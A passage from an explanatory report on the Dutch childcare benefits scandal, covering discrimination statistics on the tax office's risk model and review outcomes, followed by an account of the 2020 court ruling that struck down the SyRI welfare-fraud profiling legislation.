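The figures on the intent or gross negligence label and the FSV register require more caution. The Institute had to identify the label by searching free-text notes, which could produce false matches and miss some cases. For the FSV, it knew only that a recipient had been in the register at some point, not whether childcare benefit was the reason.

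The gap between the groups remained when the Institute compared people who used the same type of childcare, were of the same sex or had a similar number of children. The Institute did not make the same comparison for income or for having a partner, the two characteristics on which the ministry's reviewed group differed sharply from other recipients. In the government's reply of November 2022, State Secretary Aukje de Vries questioned whether the Institute had taken enough account of the recipients' demographic make-up (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). She also wrote that the office could not reproduce the analysis because it held no data on ethnicity or origin, although the Institute had built its groups from nationality and registration data that the office supplied.

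### From a statistic to an individual complaint

Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Under European case law, statistics can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination if they show either a considerable difference between groups or a smaller one that persists over time. The Institute found a considerable difference for every practice in the table and a persistent one for checks at the final settlement. It did not have to show why the differences arose or that anyone had intended them. It classed them as differences by race, which in Dutch equality law includes descent. The Dutch DPA, applying privacy law, had found only nationality discrimination.

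The presumption matters because parents could hardly have proved discrimination themselves. The Institute explains in its summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, that the office's decisions did not mention origin and that a parent's file often recorded a check but not what had prompted it. An administrative court looks mainly at the written reasons for a decision, not at how the office chose whom to check.

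Because of this presumption, the office must prove in each case that it did not discriminate. It can show either that the differences came from factors unrelated to origin or that it had an objective justification. To establish a justification, it must show that it had a legitimate aim, that it could not have achieved the aim in a less discriminatory way, and that the aim and the harm to the person were in reasonable balance.

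Seventy people had asked for a ruling by November 2022, and the Institute was to start considering their complaints in December. It hears the parent and the office, then bases its ruling on the practices that affected that parent, since a justification for one check may not hold for another. It can also find direct discrimination if origin itself played a part. Its rulings are not binding, but De Vries promised the office would follow them.

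### The origin of recognised victims

Statistics Netherlands counted people at the other end of the process, after the redress office had recognised them as victims. In June 2022 it published figures on 10,265 families. Seventy per cent had a migration background, according to the parliamentary questions and answers in Azarkan and Van Rij (2022), *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*. Farid Azarkan, the member of parliament who put the questions, cited these figures relative to Dutch people without a migration background:

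- Caribbean Dutch people were 32 times as likely to be victims;
- Surinamese Dutch people, 22 times;
- Turkish Dutch people, 8 times;
- Moroccan Dutch people, 6 times.

Azarkan did not say whether the comparison covered the whole population or only households with childcare benefit. This matters because groups differ in how often they use paid childcare and how much benefit they receive. The figures also cover only people who had applied for redress and whose cases the office had already assessed.

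As Azarkan pointed out, Caribbean Dutch people have only Dutch nationality, as do most Surinamese Dutch people. The nationality indicator did not raise their scores, so it cannot explain why these two groups had the highest figures.

The age of the citizen service number might explain part of it. In the ministry's 2022 analysis, half of the reviewed childcare group had a number no more than two years old, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. Only 21 per cent of the reviewed group lacked Dutch nationality. If both figures cover the same people, at least 29 per cent were Dutch citizens with a number that recent. Someone newly arrived from Curaçao would fit that description. The ministry did not examine this possibility.

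State secretary Marnix van Rij replied that nobody had analysed why some backgrounds were more common among the victims. He denied that the office had selected people by ethnicity, surname or place of birth, but acknowledged that several CAF investigations had concerned childminder agencies whose owners or customers had one of these backgrounds. An investigation of one such agency could affect many families from the same community.

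Victims were also often single parents with low incomes. About a fifth of the households were on social assistance when the reclaims began, and two thirds had more debts than assets.

### What happened after the model selected someone

In January 2024 the Benefits Office's successor published *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which gives the outcomes of all 26,054 childcare reviews that followed selection by the model from 2014 to 2019. Reviewers stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of cases, lowered it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. The average benefit before review was 9,971 euros a year, and the average change was a cut of 4,488 euros. In a quarter of the reviews the parent lost at least 7,684 euros.

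The 63 per cent figure does not measure how often the model was right, because reviewers applied the all-or-nothing rule and could also stop a benefit when a parent had not replied. The law required them to send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before doing so, but in 6,699 of the 10,181 cases that ended in a stop, they had asked for information and never sent a reminder.

These reviews concerned 20,022 people, of whom 4,451 (22 per cent) had since been recognised as victims, some provisionally. The office had given 2,023 of the 20,022 an intent or gross negligence label after a review. Neither figure proves that the model's selection caused the harm, since the same person could also have been through a CAF investigation or a check in another year. The 4,451 recognised victims are far fewer than the 69,500 parents who registered for redress, though not all of those parents are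 victims.

Between 2012 and 2019, the office automatically applied the label to anyone whose debt exceeded a threshold amount. A parent could therefore receive the label after a check led to a large reclaim, even if no official had examined the parent's intentions. A later sample suggested that about 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified.

### How much of the harm the model caused

Amnesty International argued in October 2021 that using nationality to score risk was racial profiling. It also argued that the self-learning model could reinforce its own bias, and that human reviewers could not effectively check the model's selections without knowing the reasons for them.

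The evidence on the nationality indicator supports the charge of profiling, but it does not show how many selections depended on that indicator. The feedback loop is harder to assess. Past selections did go back into the training data, but the odds ratio for selection by the model fell from 8.39 in 2014 to 5.74 in 2018, whereas a loop that kept growing stronger would have raised it. Figures from two years are not enough to rule out such a loop, particularly since staff kept changing the indicators and adding random samples.

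Amnesty was partly right about the human check. Reviewers left the benefit unchanged or raised it in more than a third of cases, so they did not simply endorse the model's selections. But they did not protect parents from the consequences of a missing document, and often enforced those consequences themselves.

Much of the harm also came from practices other than the model. The CAF cases had the largest difference by origin of any practice the Institute measured. The model did not select these cases, although officials consulted its scores when they assessed tips. Without the model, the office would still have had these investigations, the rule for high benefits and the all-or-nothing rule.

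Income and household type account for some of the difference by origin in the model's selections, but nobody has measured how much. Even if they accounted for all of it, the office would still have to justify legally its selection of people for being poor and single, because this would have hit people of foreign origin harder.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a study sent to parliament in December 2024, examined whether reviewers treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. Staff who had not handled the original cases went through 2,400 files. For childcare benefit, they compared 600 cases selected by the model with 600 selected because the benefit was high. They found no sign of harsher treatment in the model cases. Reviewers telephoned the parent or a third party in 96 of the model cases and 77 of the others. When a parent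 had not fully answered a request for information, reviewers sent a reminder in 32 per cent of the model cases and 7 per cent of the others.

One difference was in the opposite direction. Staff flagged the parent after 233 of the 600 model reviews, compared with 186 in the other group, so that every later application or change would go to a reviewer. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the flags rarely led to a new request for documents.

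For the study, staff drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as 100 stopped benefits from the model group and 100 from the comparison group. They could compare how reviewers had reached similar outcomes, but could not tell whether selection by the model led to a stop more often. They did not judge whether the decisions were correct, and the samples did not cover fines or labels of intent or gross negligence. The comparison failed for rent benefit because most people in the comparison group had recently been checked and hardly any received a request for information.

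Rick van Baaren and Peter van der Heijden, the two professors who supervised the study, noted that reviewers might have been unnecessarily harsh in all the groups. If so, equal treatment after selection does not show that the model was harmless, because being more likely to be checked is itself a harm when any check can be ruinous. If every review had carried the same 39 per cent risk of a stopped benefit, whatever the parent's origin, then at the selection rates of 2014 about 105 in every 10,000 recipients of foreign origin would have lost their benefit after the model selected them. That is eight times the rate for recipients of Dutch origin, which would have been 13 in every 10,000.

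The ministry had accepted the core of this argument in 2022, when it wrote that people who were more likely to be checked could also be more likely to suffer disproportionate harm, because small mistakes had such large consequences.

### The government's position on institutional racism

In a letter to parliament of 30 May 2022, State Secretary for Finance Van Rij acknowledged that institutional racism had occurred at the Benefits Office (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). He used the Institute for Human Rights' description of institutional racism as ingrained mechanisms, procedures, habits or behaviour that disadvantage groups of people because of their origin, often indirectly. The description concerns effects and does not require racist intent. Two months earlier he had called passages in a tax authority manual discriminatory but not racist, because he took racism to mean an ideology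 of superior and inferior races.

He based his conclusion about the Benefits Office on the three uses of nationality data for which the Dutch DPA had imposed a fine. He wrote that these practices could, without a proper basis, give some groups a greater chance of manual review. He described the resulting inequality as unintended.

Van Rij did not conclude that the government should stop selecting people by risk, since officials cannot check every application by hand. He relied on the Institute's November 2021 framework for judging risk profiles, and the Institute issued a new one in 2025. By the standard in his letter, a distinction between groups is unlawful discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is a suitable, necessary and proportionate way to achieve it.

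## Why a court struck down the SyRI legislation

A court in The Hague ruled on SyRI on 5 February 2020, two years before the government acknowledged institutional racism at the Benefits Office. SyRI was a separate system that the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment used to look for benefit, social security and tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Dutch DPA could examine the Benefits Office's scorecards, but the court never saw SyRI's risk model and had to judge the legislation behind it.

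### From linked files to a risk report

Dutch agencies linked files to find welfare fraud long before a law provided for SyRI. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with the living arrangements those people had reported. After criticism from the data protection authority, investigators moved this work into a protected environment called the "black box". The Tweede Kamer committee found that the black box's successor, SARI, was used seventeen times between 2011 and 2014 without a legal basis. The A in SARI stood for "anonymous", and the ministry dropped it because the data were only coded.

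SyRI got its legal basis in 2014 from section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies for work and income, and chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree, which contains the detailed rules. Both houses of parliament passed the act without debate. The Raad van State, which advises the government on legislation, warned that hardly any personal data fell outside the list of permitted data. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the government largely ignored this advice and similar criticism from the data protection authority.

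Two or more public bodies could jointly ask the minister for a SyRI project. Eligible bodies included municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service, the benefits agency UWV, the SVB (which pays state pensions) and the ministry's own inspectorate. Their request had to state the project's purpose, data, indicators and risk model. A national steering group of representatives from the same bodies advised the minister, who made the decision.

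The decree listed 17 categories of data. They covered work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, permits and education funding, as well as whether someone had health insurance or had to take a civic integration course. The judgment of The Hague District Court (2020) describes what happened to the data:

1. The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept the key in a separate file.
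2. The Inlichtingenbureau's computers checked the coded records against the risk model. Each indicator that applied added points, and a score above a preset cut-off produced a potential hit.
3. The Inlichtingenbureau decoded the potential hits and sent all the data on them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate.
4. The analysts removed false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent a risk report on each of these people or companies to the agencies involved.

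An agency could not impose a penalty based on a risk report alone. But the report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The ministry announced each project in the Government Gazette but had no duty to tell individuals that it had processed their data or reported them. People could find out whether they were in the register only by asking.

### Points for unlikely situations

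The government kept the risk model secret throughout the court case and released documents about it in June 2023. The Tweede Kamer committee's report includes the 2018 version of the model for neighbourhood projects. That version gave points for combinations of records that seemed unlikely to have an innocent explanation, with more points when an innocent explanation seemed less likely.

| Situation | Maximum score | Suspicion |
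|---|---|---|
| A homeowner receives rent benefit | 100 | Not entitled to it |
| Someone has been on social assistance for five years without claiming extra assistance | 100 | Undeclared income |
| A single benefit recipient uses less than 12 m³ of water a year | 50 | Lives elsewhere |
| A brother and sister over 30 are registered at one address | 50 | One of them lives elsewhere |
| A single benefit recipient uses more than 90 m³ of water a year | 20 | Lives with someone |
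| Someone pays dog tax for three or more dogs | 20 | Undeclared income |

Some of these indicators, such as the one for homeowners, were close to a simple legal check. Others relied on assumptions about how poor people live. The model also assigned up to 50 points to someone on social assistance who had not asked for relief from municipal taxes, and up to 50 to someone who did not receive healthcare benefit. A person who had also gone five years without extra assistance could score 200 points for not claiming money, twice the maximum for a homeowner with rent benefit. In its notes, the ministry acknowledged that someone who claimed no extra assistance might be living in severe poverty.

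According to a ministry memo from January 2018, staff had removed 36 indicators from the SyRI model, some because they were weak or unreliable, and had agreed with the Benefits Office to add two based on the office's internal risk scores for rent benefit and childcare benefit. The office's risk classification model still used the nationality indicator at that time, so adding the scores could have brought that indicator's effects into SyRI. The memo does not show whether staff added the two indicators.

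### Five projects without a result

The ministry launched five SyRI projects under the new legislation. One was called G.A.L.O.P. II. Two covered parts of Rotterdam, one the Afrikaanderwijk and the other Bloemhof and Hillesluis. The last two covered Schalkwijk in Haarlem and vulnerable neighbourhoods in Capelle aan den IJssel. At the hearing the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". According to the Tweede Kamer committee, none of the five projects produced a signal worth investigating or led to enforcement.

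Municipalities proposed the neighbourhoods, often citing the number of residents on benefits or fraud found there in the past. The committee criticised them for not comparing these areas with others. In 2007 the steering group had also called for more projects in neighbourhoods that a minister had designated as problem areas. Choosing neighbourhoods this way carried the same risk of a feedback loop as the Benefits Office's model, because the findings of one project could seem to justify the next.

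The lack of results from these five projects gives no support to the claim that SyRI was good at finding fraud, though it does not prove that the neighbourhoods were free of it. It also means the projects did not lead to reclaims like those in the benefits scandal. The court case was about the linking and searching of residents' data.

### The parties and the secret model

A coalition sued the State in March 2018. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, the foundation Privacy First and an organisation of independent psychotherapists. The National Client Council, which represents benefit recipients, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari also took part. The trade union federation FNV joined later.

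The court did not admit the claims of the Client Council, which is not a legal person, or of the two writers, who had not shown any concrete connection between SyRI and their own lives. Such a connection was difficult to show because the State did not tell people that it had processed their data. The four other organisations could sue because they represented wider interests. Privacy First, for example, represented the interests of everyone in the Netherlands.

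Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a brief although he was not a party to the case, which is unusual in the Netherlands. The American Society of International Law quotes his warning that SyRI posed significant potential threats to human rights, particularly for the poorest. He also thought the system appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019). Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the brief probably influenced the outcome.

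The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts to find discrepancies. It denied using self-learning methods or predicting who would commit an offence, and argued that the legislation contained enough safeguards. But it refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check the State's description.

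### The test under Article 8

Dutch courts may test acts of parliament against human rights treaties, but not against the constitution. The court tested the SyRI legislation against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society.

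Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court considered the interference serious because SyRI could use so much of people's data without their knowledge. It also held that a risk report had a significant effect on someone's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed.

**Legal basis.** The law must be accessible and clear enough for people to foresee how it may affect them. The court did not decide whether the SyRI legislation met this standard because the legislation failed the necessity test anyway. The European Court of Human Rights had taken the same approach in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police storage of fingerprints and DNA.

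**Legitimate aim.** The court accepted that fighting fraud served the country's economic wellbeing, and agreed that the government should use new technology for it.

In assessing necessity and fair balance, the court first accepted that there was a pressing social need. It relied on the State's fraud estimates, which the claimants had not contested, including PwC's 2013 figure for social security fraud. When the claimants objected that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, the court replied that Article 8 did not require the State to prove beforehand that the instrument worked.

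The court struck down the legislation because it did not strike a fair balance between this aim and the intrusion. The court assessed that balance using the GDPR principles that people should be able to know what happens to their data and that the government should use only the data it needs for a specific purpose. Neither the act nor the decree specified which facts could justify suspicion, how the model worked or how the inspectorate validated it. This made it very hard for people to defend themselves against a risk report. Those who had no report also could not check whether the government had been right to process their data.

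The safeguards were also too weak for so much data. Each agency assessed only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data before a project began. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members had an interest in finding fraud. The inspectorate had a seat in that group, could take part in projects and made the final selection. The State had carried out one privacy assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR applied. It could not explain why it had done none for the individual projects, although there were only five.

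### Discrimination as a risk

The claimants argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods, because searching them produced more findings there and confirmed their reputation. The court held that using SyRI only in such areas was not necessarily unlawful. But because SyRI used so much data and relied on risk profiles, the court saw a risk that it would unintentionally make connections based on bias, for instance about low social status or an immigration background.

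The State could not show that it had dealt with the risk of discrimination, because outsiders could not examine the model. Analysts checked for false positives, but this did not solve the problem because their method was also secret. The court considered transparency more important because discrimination was possible, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The Tweede Kamer committee later wrote that the court had found a real risk of indirect discrimination and stigmatisation, which is somewhat stronger than what the judgment said.

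The judgment leaves three factual and legal questions open:

- **Whether SyRI discriminated.** The court identified a risk (paragraph 6.93) but could not assess whether the State had sufficiently neutralised it (6.94).
- **Whether it used self-learning methods.** The court could not verify the State's denial (6.49). It found that the legislation left room for such methods (6.51), but assumed that SyRI did not use them at the time (6.63).
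- **Whether it broke the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.** Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The court found that a risk report had such a significant effect (6.59), but gave no opinion on whether it was an automated decision or whether an exception applied (6.60).

### A strong precedent or a narrow ruling

The court declared section 65 and chapter 5a non-binding for the four organisations and the people they represent. Section 64, the general basis for sharing data between these agencies, remained in force. The court did not order the State to disclose the models from two of the projects, because the claimants could request them through an administrative procedure. It also did not order the State to destroy the data.

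Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), which reproduces a UN press release, reports that the court ordered an immediate halt to SyRI. The judgment contains no such order, although SyRI could not lawfully continue without its legal basis. In the release, Alston called the decision a strong precedent for other courts. Human Rights Watch (2020) also considered it an important precedent, partly because of what the court said about privacy assessments for each project. The ruling soon led UWV to begin reviewing its own fraud systems and many municipal councils to question the legality of theirs, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*.

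Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the judgment important for its emphasis on transparency, but think it offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general because it depends so much on the facts of this case. They also find it slightly odd, though not a serious problem, that the court used the GDPR to interpret a human rights treaty instead of applying the GDPR directly.

Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) argue in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* that by skipping the question of legal basis, the court treated secrecy as a defect that a government could repair with other safeguards. They welcome the court's attention to discrimination but warn that treating discrimination as a matter of transparency could make a social and political problem look like a technical one. In their view, knowing how a system works is only a precondition for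 deciding whether the state should treat people this way at all.

The court wrote that the State needed to provide insight into the model or further safeguards to make up for the lack of it (6.95), but it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves (6.102). A government could therefore try again with less data, an independent review and a model that outsiders can check. The ruling is a stronger precedent for requiring governments to justify such systems than for banning them, because the State could not rely on safeguards that nobody was able to verify.

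### The later law on data sharing

The State did not appeal, so no higher court has ruled on SyRI. By then the government was also working on a broader law on data sharing, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act). Appelman and colleagues called the bill arguably more draconian than the SyRI legislation. According to Computable, FNV and the National Client Council feared that it would lead to new benefits scandals. The Dutch DPA opposed several drafts. Parliament passed an amended version in June 2024.

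The WGS has been in force since 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships and sets conditions for their work against organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets. One of the four is the network of Care and Safety Houses, which deal with people who have complex problems. According to ICTRecht's *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act mean for involved organisations*, private parties can also take part in the data sharing. Unlike the SyRI legislation, the law provides for notifying people when organisations exchange their data.

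The WGS does not restore SyRI's legal basis, but the government can add partnerships to the four the law covers. An amending act, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), guarantees parliament a role in those decisions. This matters because parliament had approved the SyRI legislation without debate.

### What the court could establish without the model

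The court could invalidate SyRI's legal basis without seeing the risk model, and without an admissible claimant who could show personal harm. The State had to justify the interference, and its secrecy counted against it. That secrecy also prevented the court from finding out how SyRI had treated people. The indicators published since then do not answer that question, because they do not show who scored above the cut-off. Researchers would need the scores and a comparison by origin and income. The Institute for Human Rights made such a comparison by origin for childcare benefit.
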